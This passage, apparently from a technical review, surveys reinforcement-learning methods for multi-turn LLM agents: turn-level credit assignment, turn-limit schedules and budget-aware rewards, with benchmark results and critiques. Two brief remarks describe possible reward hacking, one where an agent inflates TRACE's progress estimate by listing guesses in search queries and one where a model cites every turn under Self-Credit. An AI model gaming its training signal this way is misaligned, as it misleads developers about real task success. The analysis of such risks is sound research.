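The perfume episode shows what these settings do. Suppose the gap is 4 at the start, 3 after the search that names Britney Spears, 0.5 after the search that gives her birthplace, and still 0.5 after the unnecessary third search. The last three columns give each search's advantage when the outcome advantage is +1, −1 or 0:

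| Search | Basic credit | Averaged credit | Success (+1) | Failure (−1) | Every attempt fails (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The perfume | 0.29 | 0.71 | +1.35 | −1.06 | +0.14 |
| The birthplace | 1.79 | 1.00 | +1.46 | −1.06 | +0.20 |
| The town | 0 | 0 | +1.32 | −1.32 | 0 |

When the agent succeeds, the pointless search is rewarded almost as much as the useful ones. When it fails, the useful searches are still penalized, but less. The largest difference is in the last column. When every attempt fails, GRPO provides no learning signal, while TRACE can still reinforce the searches that found something. That may be why TRACE began to improve earlier than GRPO in the training curves that Tao and colleagues published.

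On BrowseComp-Plus, TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model to 35.6%, compared with 30.0% for GRPO, and a 30-billion-parameter model to 42.6%, compared with 36.4%. It also beat GRPO on three benchmarks that use the live web. Measuring progress by the raw change in log-probability lowered the smaller model's score to 32.4%, and giving the turn credit too much weight lowered it to 31.1%. Each ablation was run only once.

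The method requires an extra pass of the frozen model over the rollout to score the answer at each point. It also needs a short correct answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would carry over directly to programming, where the correct output may be a change to several files and many different changes would work.

An agent could also game the estimate, though the experiments did not show this. If it listed likely answers in its search query, the correct answer might become more predictable without any evidence for it. The rule that pointless searches can't raise the total doesn't prevent this, and the rule holds exactly only for the basic credit, before the averaging.

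### Judging an action after the outcome is known

Another approach compares how likely an action was when the agent took it with how likely it looks once the outcome is known. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapt this idea from earlier work on reinforcement learning. The central quantity is a ratio:

ρ = h(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

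The ratio ρ is the probability of action a in state s among episodes that went on to succeed, divided by the policy's ordinary probability of that action in s. By Bayes' theorem, ρ also equals the chance of success after the action divided by the overall chance of success from that state. If opening a certain page raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%, ρ is 2, and the action gets twice the ordinary credit.

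Estimating h is the hard part, as *GraphHCA* (2026) also points out. Tan and colleagues put the successful outcome into the model's prompt and calculate the probability the model then assigns to each action. This takes little compute because the model only has to score existing text, and it took 8.3% of the training time.

But their method, HCAPO, divides an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the same rollout, rather than by the action's ordinary probability, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.9 with or without knowledge of the outcome, while a clever one goes from 0.1 to 0.3. The true ratios are 1 and 3. The average hindsight probability is 0.6, so HCAPO's ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and the routine action gets extra credit for being predictable. Tan and colleagues limit this effect by setting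 negative corrections in successful rollouts to zero, so the clever action would lose its bonus but not be penalized.

HCAPO solved 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO. The 0.6-point lead over GiGPO is much smaller than the variation between seeds. On WebShop, HCAPO reached 73.8%, compared with the 72.8% listed for GiGPO. GiGPO reached 75.2% without dividing by the standard deviation, but Tan and colleagues leave that result out of their table. The baseline figures come from earlier papers, not new runs.

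HCAPO reached 96.9% on ALFWorld with an additional step that spreads credit over neighbouring turns, so a better method could raise the score only slightly. Tan and colleagues also warn that small models may judge their own actions poorly.

### Letting the agent name its useful turns

Self-Credit, by Yin and colleagues, uses the model to identify which turns mattered. When the context fills up, the model writes a summary of its history and cites the turns that held important evidence. For each cited turn, the training program multiplies the rollout's advantage by a weight. Uncited turns keep a weight of 1.

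A model that was rewarded for its citations could learn to cite everything. Self-Credit therefore checks each citation against other rollouts of the same task, matching two searches if they returned largely the same documents:

| The cited turn is in | Rollouts that cite a matching turn | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A successful rollout | Two or more successes, no failures | Large boost |
| A successful rollout | At least one failure | 1 |
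| A successful rollout | Any other case | Ordinary boost |
| A failed rollout | Two or more failures, no successes | Extra penalty |
| A failed rollout | Any other case | 1 |

The weights never change the sign of an advantage, so a good search in a failed rollout still gets a penalty. When every attempt fails, there is no advantage for the weights to multiply.

On BrowseComp-Plus, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% with Self-Credit and 27.7% with GRPO, averaged over three seeds. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% and 33.3%. The GRPO agents had no summaries, so this comparison combines the effects of credit assignment and memory. SUPO is a fairer baseline because it uses summaries but gives every turn the same credit. It scored 32.1% with the smaller model and 36.9% with the larger one, which is 8.5 and 10.1 points below Self-Credit.

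The test set had only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points. The 5.6-point lead over ECHO, the strongest rival at the larger size, amounts to four or five questions. Using more seeds reduces the random variation from training but not from the choice of test questions.

The ablations suggest that the method is fragile. Without the extra penalty for repeated failures, the smaller model searched excessively, failed to settle on an answer, and fell to 26.5%. It scored 28.9% without the checks against other rollouts, and 27.7% with the checks applied to every turn instead of only the cited ones. All three scores are below that of SUPO, which uses uniform credit, so a badly chosen form of turn credit can evidently be worse than none. Random citations scored 32.5%, about the same as SUPO.

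Summaries are useful for long episodes anyway, so the citations add little overhead. But the trained agents take more turns. The larger model averages 39, compared with 13 for GRPO.

### How the task, the rewards and the starting model matter

All these methods try to extract turn-level credit from a final result. Wang and Ammanabrolu instead varied how often the environment gave a reward. They compared PPO and GRPO with RLOO, a simpler algorithm that takes each rollout's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts of the same task. All three could learn stably. More frequent rewards made training faster, but final performance and stability depended heavily on the algorithm, and each algorithm needed its own tuning. The best algorithm for a single final reward may therefore not be the best when rewards arrive at every turn.

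Results also depend on the difficulty of the environment. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PPO reached 88% on the basic version, 68% with four times as many rooms, and 54% with four times as many objects. Extra objects should also make GiGPO's comparisons rarer, since the same room with different objects in it is a different state.

Some of these methods are even less suited to software tasks, because an agent that edits files will seldom return to an identical state and there is no short answer to predict. A critic could still be used, but we can't tell from Wang and Ammanabrolu's figures whether it would perform best, because their TextWorld results across difficulty levels come from PPO and the corresponding software results come from GRPO. On SWE-Gym, which consists of programming problems from real projects, GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter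 model from 1.8% to 9.6% on the problems with the longest solutions.

They also found that, for a fixed budget, some split between imitation and reinforcement learning works best. In the other comparisons, however, GiGPO and TRACE started from models that had not been trained on demonstrations of the task. Demonstrations would make early successes more common, so more of GRPO's groups would contain both successes and failures. The advantage of turn-level credit might then shrink, though this is a guess that none of these experiments tested.

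### When other teams run the same method

Each team that proposed a method also chose the settings for its rivals. Feng and colleagues gave every algorithm the same settings, which is fair in one sense, but the same settings needn't suit every algorithm equally well. GiGPO is the most useful case because two later teams ran it themselves as a baseline:

| Team | Task | Model | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
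| Feng and colleagues | ALFWorld | 7B | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| Feng and colleagues | WebShop | 7B | 66.1% | 72.8% |
| Tao and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 4B | 30.0% | 27.7% |
| Tao and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 30B | 36.4% | 33.0% |
| Yin and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 8B | 27.7% | 26.1% |
| Yin and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 32B | 33.3% | 38.2% |
| Yin and colleagues | GAIA | Gemma4-E4B | 34.3% | 13.3% |

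GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. GiGPO won in its inventors' own tests but lost in four of the five later comparisons. This could be because the later teams had less reason to tune it carefully, or because they used harder search tasks in which states rarely recur. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

The comparison shows that GiGPO can perform worse than GRPO in practice. One possible reason is that all rollouts of a task share their first state, so GiGPO always has at least one group to compare. With a discount, the first action of a short successful episode gets more credit than the first action of a long one. If the later teams kept the discount, this would favor shorter episodes, and the GiGPO agents in Yin and colleagues' tests took fewer turns than the GRPO agents. The smaller GiGPO agent never opened a document that contained the evidence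 it needed.

Scores can differ more between laboratories than between methods. Ren and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus. Ren's team scored 39.3% and Tao's team scored 30.0%. Tao's team reached 35.6% with TRACE, which is still below Ren's GRPO score. The teams used different training data and settings, so this isn't evidence against TRACE, but it means that TRACE and MPO can't be ranked by their published scores.

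The results within each paper are more consistent. Each method beat GRPO in the main tests of the paper that introduced it, often by more than the variation between seeds where that was reported. This is decent evidence that GRPO's uniform credit can be improved on, but weaker evidence that better credit caused the gains, because removing the model's reasoning also raised scores. On ALFWorld, Zhang and Zhang gained 9 to 11 points over GRPO just by having the model act without reasoning first, while GiGPO gained 13 to 14 over the same baseline scores. In the Turn-PPO experiments, switching off a 1.7-billion-parameter model's reasoning raised its WebShop reward with Turn-PPO from 0.55 to 0.80. Choosing between turn-level and token-level PPO changed that model's reward by at most 0.03.

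## Experiments that vary how long an episode may last

Some experiments keep the algorithm fixed and vary the turn limit, whereas comparisons of credit-assignment methods usually do the reverse. During training, the limit affects which attempts can succeed, and therefore which behavior the updates reinforce. After training, it affects how much of that behavior the agent can use before the episode ends.

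### Longer reasoning or more turns

An agent with computing power to spare can reason longer before each action or take more actions. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Thinking vs. Doing*, using 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. They allowed Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model 30 turns, though most tasks need about six. The model solved 24% of the tasks.

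To make the model take more turns, they prompted it to reconsider after it declared a task finished. It reversed its decision about a quarter of the time, and success rose to at least 28%. To make its reasoning longer, they prompted it to think again before each action. They also sampled several candidate actions per turn and took the most common one. With a similar number of tokens, neither alternative raised success by as much as three points.

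Their explanation is that another turn can bring new information, while more reasoning only reorganizes what the agent already has. This is plausible, but a gain of five points is only about three tasks out of 62. The prompt to reconsider also corrects a simpler fault, stopping too early. In one example, the agent found the right address on a page and declared success, although the task was to change the address. Too many prompts to reconsider lowered success again, so the team turned to training.

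### Training that starts with short episodes

Shen and colleagues first trained agents with fixed limits of 5, 10 and 20 turns, using filtered imitation. The agent limited to five turns improved quickly and then got worse. In tests that allowed many more turns, it often stopped early, as one would predict from Pardo and colleagues' work on time limits. The five-turn runs also produced fewer successes to learn from, which may explain part of the decline.

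The agent with 20 turns learned slowly. At first it came to favor going back and clicking random links, because filtered imitation copies every action in a successful attempt, whether or not it helped. A generous limit allows an agent to spend a dozen turns on unhelpful actions and still succeed.

The team's remedy, called TTI (Test-Time Interaction), raises the limit as training proceeds. They tried two schedules, where i is the number of the training iteration:

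- Additive: the smaller of 10 + i and 30
- Multiplicative: the smaller of 10 × i and 30

After ten iterations, the additive schedule reached 29.5% on the 62 tasks and the multiplicative one 32.25%, a gap of less than two tasks. The multiplicative schedule also raised the limit to 30 turns by the third iteration, while the additive one had reached only 20 by the tenth. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a faster increase from the benefit of a higher final limit.

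A larger experiment gives better evidence. The team trained separate agents for the full WebArena (812 test tasks) and WebVoyager (427 test tasks on live websites), using about 11,000 synthetic training tasks for WebArena and 128,000 for WebVoyager.

| Turn limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 throughout | 45.2% | 19.0% |
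| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Starting with long episodes made the WebVoyager agent worse than it was before training. Its episodes quickly grew longer as it began to explore aimlessly. With a rising limit, episodes first got shorter, then grew longer once the limit reached 30. The agent went back and started new searches more often, and wrote less reasoning per turn.

The rising limit did not help on every site. On GitHub, the agent trained with it solved 45.2% of tasks, compared with 70.9% for the agent trained with ten turns, and the gap on Amazon was similar. The rising-limit agent sometimes left a site to search the web when the site's own filters would have been enough.

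Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, tested the same idea with GRPO, which also learns from failures. Their schedule raises the turn limit by an adaptive increment after a set number of updates. In a search task, an agent that started with ten turns earned more reward at first and then collapsed. An agent with five turns learned steadily but reached a plateau. The staged agent started more slowly and finished above both. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the final scores were:

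| Task | Before training | Ordinary training | Staged limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Search questions | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| TextCraft, a crafting game | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| BabyAI, a grid world | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| SciWorld, simulated experiments | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% |

The staged agent did better in all five environments, but some of the gains are small. The WebArena percentages correspond to a test set of 50 tasks, so the staged agent completed two more tasks there. Its gains correspond to 17 tasks on search questions and 13 on SciWorld.

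The two teams used different algorithms, models and tasks, so their agreement is good evidence that long episodes can be harmful early in training. It doesn't establish a safe starting length, because ten turns was too many for the search agent but was the short setting for the web agents. Motwani and colleagues lengthened the problems in stages, whereas this method keeps the tasks the same and raises the turn limit, so the longest tasks count as failures until the limit rises.

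### Letting the agent decide how often to look

A turn limit is less restrictive if the agent can take several actions per turn. In the RAGEN experiments, success in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rose with the number of actions allowed per turn, up to six, and then fell. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose how many actions to take. At each decision, its 7-billion-parameter model plans eight actions and carries out the first one, two, four or eight before looking at the result. The episode ends after a fixed number of decisions, such as 6 in Sokoban and 15 in a sliding puzzle.

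Varying the number of actions an agent takes before it looks at the result can help in Sokoban, where a wrong push can be irreversible. In one published puzzle, an agent that always took four actions miscounted its pushes and trapped a box, while PACE made a single risky push, looked at the result, and then took longer runs of safe moves. A short proof generalizes the benefit. Suppose an agent that takes a fixed number of actions reaches a certain situation with probability ρ, and taking a different number there would raise its chance of success by Δ. Changing the number only in that situation raises the overall chance of success by ρ × Δ. If ρ = 0.3 and Δ = 0.2, the gain is six percentage points.

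The model learned from demonstrations, then trained with GRPO under the cap. In all seven test settings, it outperformed the best agent that took a fixed number of actions per decision, and it made fewer decisions. The gain was 15.6 points on the sliding puzzle, 3.1 on Sokoban, and 8.6 to 13.1 on household and science tasks. In one group of science tasks, the agent took all eight actions in 82.9% of its decisions, yet its success rate was 20 points higher than that of an agent that always took eight. The few decisions with fewer actions may have mattered a great deal, though the experiment doesn't identify which ones did.

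These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of choosing the number, because the fixed agents used the model trained with variable runs rather than a model trained separately for each fixed number. With its best fixed number, the model solved 34.4% of Sokoban puzzles before reinforcement learning and 32.8% afterwards, while PACE solved 35.9%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 64 puzzles, which would mean PACE solved only one more than the model did before reinforcement learning. On the sliding puzzle, PACE still leads that earlier model by 12.5 percentage points.

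PACE also differs from the other agents in this report in that it writes no reasoning and never sees its remaining budget. An agent that reasons in text may not time its decisions as well without training. When Li and colleagues prompted GPT-5.6-Terra to choose its own number of actions, on Sokoban it beat the best fixed number they tested (57.8% against 43.8%), but it did worse on short science tasks (46.3% against 58.2%).

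### Counting attempts and turns together

A higher score after training can mean that the agent solves new tasks or that it solves the same tasks more reliably. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced a measure called Pass@(K,T) to separate these possibilities. It is the probability that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each may use at most T turns. If an agent makes n attempts at a task with limit T, and c of them succeed, the estimate is

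Pass@(K,T) = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that K attempts drawn from the n are all failures. With two successes in 64 attempts, the measure is 3% for K = 1, 24% for K = 8 and 100% for K = 64. Raising K shows whether the agent can solve the task at all, and raising T shows whether more interaction helps.

Zhai and colleagues argue that the measure cannot fall as the turn limit T grows, because an attempt that succeeds in three turns would also succeed with a limit of five. This holds only if the agent behaves the same way under both limits, which it may not do if the prompt states the limit.

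A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on 200 search questions. On 100 test questions that required two searches in sequence, it did slightly worse than the original model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better with 64 (81% against 77%). In earlier findings on mathematics problems, by contrast, the original model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew.

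However, there is only weak evidence that training made new questions solvable. The trained model solved five questions that the original never solved in 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. The original model would also fail all 64 attempts more often than not on a question it answers correctly 1% of the time. GRPO's advantage over imitation is clearer. A model trained on demonstrations for the same 200 questions failed nine test questions that the GRPO model solved, and solved only one that the GRPO model did not.

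### When turns are few

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to a wider range of tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to cross an icy grid, write programs, call tools and query databases. In the programming task, the agent submits a program, sees which tests it fails, and revises it. The prompt includes the turn limit and the number of turns remaining.

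As K grew, the trained models outperformed the original models on every task, including in an additional test on command-line work. The results were different when the researchers fixed K at 8 and lowered T. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the success rates were:

| Task (full turn limit) | Original, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Original, all turns | Trained, all turns |
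|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy grid (70) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Programming (10) | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Tool calls (24) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Database queries (10) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The trained model outperformed the original on every type of task when it had all its turns, but did worse on every type when both were limited to a quarter of them. Some gr id and tool tasks are impossible in so few turns, but this doesn't explain the reversal, because the original model had the same limit and a single good submission can solve any of the programming or database tasks.

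A likely reason is that training always used the full limit. An agent that can submit ten programs and earns a reward only for the final result gains little by making the first one good. The stated limit was also the same in every training episode, so the model had no chance to learn how to adapt to a smaller one. In the programming task, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097.

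### Better actions or better recovery

Zhu and colleagues collected situations from the middle of episodes, half from the original model's episodes and half from the trained model's, to compare single actions. Each model produced 16 next actions for every situation. On the grid, they calculated exactly how good each move was, assuming perfect play afterwards. For programming, they scored each action by the share of tests that the submitted program passed.

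The trained model's actions were better on average than the original model's in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid situations. Ties could explain why these figures are below 50%, but the trained model's average quality was also no higher.

The result changed after a mistake. The researchers inserted a random move that took the agent farther from the goal, or had a small model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained model then chose the better action in 67.3% of programming situations and 65.7% of grid situations. It also finished more of these tasks:

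| Task, continued after an inserted error | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Icy grid | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| Programming | 22.9% | 38.5% |

Results were similar for real errors. In 191 partial episodes that contained a failed tool call, the trained model's next action fixed the problem 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original model.

The grid result seems odd because the best move from a position doesn't depend on how the agent got there, even if it got there by a bad move. The original model may follow its earlier plan as though the bad move had not happened, while the trained model uses the current position. Inserted errors may also lead to different kinds of positions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

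The programming score has a different weakness. It counts only the tests a program passes now, so a submission that fails but reveals what is wrong gets no credit. Some of the trained model's "worse" actions could therefore be useful experiments. Even so, good recovery is little help when a mistake can't be undone, as in Zhu and colleagues' examples of financial and database operations.

### What the likelihoods can explain

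The same team asked how a model could solve more tasks without choosing better individual actions. They took episodes from the command-line benchmark and calculated how probable each action was under the original model. The average negative log-probability was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the original model's. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so the trained model was mostly choosing actions that the original might also have chosen.

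But small differences compound over an episode. A gap of 1.95 makes a typical action about seven times less probable, and a 20-turn sequence about 10¹⁷ times less probable. The original model could therefore be able to produce each step of a solution and still almost never produce the full sequence.

Zhu and colleagues subtracted each response's log-probability under the original model from its log-probability under the trained model, then summed these differences over each episode. The sum reached about 228 for successful episodes from the trained model, compared with 26 for successful episodes from the original. They take this as a sign that training teaches the model to combine plausible actions into long sequences.

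The second measurement is weaker support than it appears. On average, a model's own outputs are more probable under that model than under any other, so any change to the model would produce a positive total. The total also includes the reasoning, which the comparison of single actions leaves out, so a trained model that only worded its reasoning differently could produce a large total without acting differently. The team repeated the calculation on pairs of episodes with similar lengths and still found a large gap, which rules out length as the whole explanation but does not rule out wording.

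### Process signals and mixed turn limits

If the problem is that the final reward gives little information about single actions, rewards for each action should help, and on the grid they did. Rewards based on the exact value of every move preserved the trained model's advantage when it had few turns, and so did GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. For tool calls, nobody can calculate the exact value of an action, and GiGPO and PPO did about as well as plain GRPO under tight limits. Grades from 0 to 10 that a strong language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, gave each action were not consistently useful either.

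Their alternative, BudgetMix, leaves the reward alone and varies the limit. For each group of attempts at a task, it draws one limit at random from

⌈k × Tmax / 10⌉, for k = 1, 2, …, 10

where Tmax is the full limit and the brackets mean rounding up. A task with ten turns gets a limit between 1 and 10. The prompt states the limit and the turns left, and an attempt that runs out without success earns zero. All attempts in a group share the same limit, which matters for GRPO because an attempt with more turns would otherwise look better than its rivals simply for having had more time.

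Across three algorithms, two model sizes and four tasks, BudgetMix raised average success over full-limit training by 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters. It did better in every comparison at these reduced limits. With all the turns, it gained 1.3 points on average but did slightly worse in two of 24 cases. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, programming success with a quarter of the turns was 45.5% with BudgetMix and 31.5% with full-limit training, compared with 42.8% for the original model. With BudgetMix, the quality of single actions no longer declined during training.

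This is strong evidence that the loss under tight limits comes from how the model trains and is avoidable in reinforcement learning. It is less clear which part of BudgetMix is responsible for the improvement. Short limits reward useful early actions, and varied limits also reward the model for using the limit stated in its prompt. A run that varied the limit without stating it would separate these two effects. BudgetMix also trains on the same range of limits that the tests use, so the results don't show how it would do beyond the full limit. The team also didn't compare it with a limit that rises during training. Starting with long episodes caused trouble in the experiments with fixed long limits. BudgetMix also includes long episodes from the first update, but it mixes them with short ones.

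### When 300 steps are available

Allowing more turns doesn't help an agent that can't use them effectively. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 existing agents on 538 tasks in desktop programs for work such as video editing and 3D design. The hardest tasks take more than 50 steps, where a step is one action such as a click. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest success rate on tasks with fixed instructions, at 33.8%. GPT-5.4 had the highest on tasks in which a simulated user adds or changes instructions along the way, at 27.6%.

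Raising the limit from 100 steps to 300 added only a few successes. Fresh attempts helped more. On a subset of the fixed-instruction tasks, Kimi-K2.6 solved 28.7% in one attempt and 45.6% in at least one of six attempts. An agent that has gone wrong may gain more from starting over than from continuing, although six attempts use more steps in total and somebody has to recognize the successful one. Wang and colleagues changed the limit only in testing, so their results don't show what the models could learn from training with 300 steps.

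### Planning or recovery

Zhu and colleagues found that their trained models chose slightly worse actions than the original model near the start of an episode and gained an advantage only later. This suggests that extra turns in training did not teach the models to plan, since planning should have improved their early actions and reduced the number of turns they needed. In the search experiments of Zhai and colleagues, neither the original nor the trained model benefited from more than two turns. Training raised the success rate at two turns but did not lead to longer chains of searches.

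The published episodes also contain more recovery than planning. In one WebArena task, Xi and colleagues' untrained model clicked the same dead link until it ran out of turns, while the trained model reached an error page, went back, and used the search box to find the forum it needed. The TTI agent learned to abandon a recipe that lacked a baking temperature and try others. But it did not always act on errors it had noticed, and it submitted a software project from 2021 after noting that the task asked for one from 2022.

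These results don't rule out teaching planning through reinforcement learning. When the limit is generous and only the end result counts, correcting a mistake is rewarded as much as avoiding it, and recovery may be easier to learn. PACE could make only a few decisions, so it had to decide in advance how far to rely on its plan. BudgetMix improved single actions by sometimes allowing only one or two turns. What an agent learns from extra turns seems to depend on whether it also has to work without them.

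All the training experiments here used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and most used limits of 30 turns or fewer. In the GRPO runs of Zhu and colleagues, when the models had only a quarter of their turns, training lowered success more for the larger model than for the smaller one in all four tasks. In programming, success fell by 11.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 4.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and larger models might make better first attempts and need to recover less often, but these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models grow.

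## Experiments that tell the agent its budget and charge it for overspending

BudgetMix states the turn limit in the prompt and gives no reward to an attempt that runs out of turns. Developers can instead state a budget to a model that has never trained with one, which takes almost no extra work. They can also let the agent exceed its budget during training and reduce its reward when it does.

### Stating the budget without training

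Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, used prompts to tell search agents their budget. After every tool result, the surrounding program adds a short text called the Budget Tracker to the context. It lists the calls used and remaining for each tool, and ends with "Make the best use of the available resources." The opening prompt also contains advice on how to search when the budget is large or small.

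Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could each run up to 100 searches and visit up to 100 pages per question. The tracker raised accuracy for all three models on all three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 12.6% to 14.6%.

Without the tracker, this model averaged 13.8 searches when allowed 30 and only 14.2 when allowed 100, because it usually stopped once it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. With a budget of ten calls per tool, the tracker raised its accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, about the level it reached without the tracker on a budget of 100. Part of the gain came from using more of the small budget, as searches rose from 7.9 to 8.5 per question and page visits from 0.6 to 1.1.

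The benefit was much larger in programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of 50 tool calls solved 36.8% without the tracker and 55.4% with it, using about 46 calls either way. The agent averaged 54 calls when it was allowed 70, so a limit of 50 probably often stopped it before it submitted its work. A countdown would help it submit in time. With a limit of 70, the gain from the tracker shrank to seven percentage points.

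Smaller models did not benefit in the same way. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) stated a call budget in the prompt of an untrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Its success rate on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, fell from 40.2% to 35.4%, and it made slightly more calls than before. Sun and colleagues found that budget messages at every turn were ineffective for a 7-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning.

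Telling a capable model its budget therefore seems to help when it would otherwise stop with calls left or run out before submitting its work. Model size may not fully explain the results, because the wording of the budget messages also differed between these tests. The tracker combines a number with advice, and the experiments don't show which matters more.

Liu and colleagues gained more from BATS, a further system they built around the model. BATS makes a plan, checks each proposed answer, and starts a new attempt while calls remain. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BrowseComp to 24.6%, or to 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed the check.

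### What an overspent episode earns

Lamb and colleagues tested whether training could replace that machinery. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mostly on AppWorld, where an agent carries out everyday tasks in simulated apps. The agent writes Python code that calls the apps' APIs, and one block of code can contain several calls. They also used BabyAI, a grid world where one turn can contain several moves.

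The prompt states the task and then the total budget. After every turn, the program adds a line with the amount remaining, such as "Budget remaining 4 of 10 steps". If the agent has overspent, the line gives zero remaining and the size of the excess. The advice in the prompt depends on the resource:

- Under a turn budget, it recommends putting independent API calls into one block of code.
- Under a call budget, it recommends not looking up anything twice, since batching saves nothing.
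- Under a token budget, it has the agent state how many tokens the next turn will use before writing it.

To choose realistic budgets, the researchers first trained an agent on task success alone and measured how much of each resource it used. They then set six budgets per resource, from the 1st to the 90th percentile of that usage. For the larger model on AppWorld, these ranged from 10 to 29 turns, 10 to 29 API calls, or 896 to 3,904 tokens. Each group of eight rollouts shared one task and one budget. The researchers trained a separate policy for each resource in each environment, and each policy learned all six budgets.

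Two measures describe the results. Success within budget is the share of episodes that solve the task without overspending. Natural compliance is the share of episodes that end within budget without being forced to, whether or not they solve the task, so an agent that gave up immediately would have perfect compliance and no successes.

The researchers compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. Let R be 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and let C be the amount spent divided by the budget. An agent that takes 12 turns on a budget of 10 has C = 1.2. Five of the rewards work as follows:

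| Reward | Return within budget | Return over budget | Success that overspends by 20% | Failure that overspends by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | R | None, because the episode stops at the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R | R + 1 − 2σ(2(C − 1)) | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Dual | R | R − ½ min(C − 1, 1) − Λ | 0.40 to 0.90 | −0.60 to −0.10 |

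Under Trunc, the episode ends after the tenth turn, so the agent gets no reward even though it would have succeeded in the twelfth. Gate-Neg comes from the training of effort levels in Kimi K3, a large Chinese model.

In Sigmoid-Gate, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the agent overspends by 20%, σ(0.4) is about 0.599, so the reward for a success is 2 − 2σ(0.4), or about 0.80. If the agent spent twice its budget, the reward would be about 0.24.

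Dual makes two deductions from the reward. The first grows with the size of the overspend and is 0.10 here. The second, Λ, is the same however large the overspend, and each budget has its own Λ. It starts at zero, rises when more than 5% of the rollouts at that budget overspend, and falls when fewer do. For the larger model, if half of the rollouts at one budget kept overspending, each update that included that budget would raise Λ by 0.06 × (0.50 − 0.05), or 0.027. Λ would reach its cap of 0.5 after about 19 such updates. The cap ensures that a success that overspends never receives a lower reward than a failure within budget.

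### Which charges worked best

The untrained models did poorly even though their prompts contained the same budget information and advice. With 36 turns, the larger one solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Training on task success alone improved these results, but the agents still often overspent. The better budget-dependent rewards raised both measures further.

Lamb and colleagues ranked the rewards by mean regret, the average gap between a reward's success within budget and that of the best reward at each budget. Dual had the lowest mean regret, at 2.92 percentage points, followed by Gate (3.33), Sigmoid-Gate (3.82), Gate-Neg (6.00) and Trunc (7.56). Sigmoid-Gate was most often the best reward at an individual budget, and Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance.

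Most of these comparisons rest on one training seed. In one AppWorld setting, the team ran two more seeds for Sigmoid-Gate and for Linear-Mag, which penalizes only the size of the overspend. Results differed between seeds by a few points for Sigmoid-Gate and by about ten for Linear-Mag at intermediate budgets, so the 0.9-point gap between Dual and Sigmoid-Gate is too small to rank them. Linear-Mag's regret of 14.01 is more informative, because Linear-Mag generally stayed behind Sigmoid-Gate at tight and intermediate budgets across the seeds. Gate is the most useful result for a developer, because it has nothing to tune and did about as well as the more elaborate designs.

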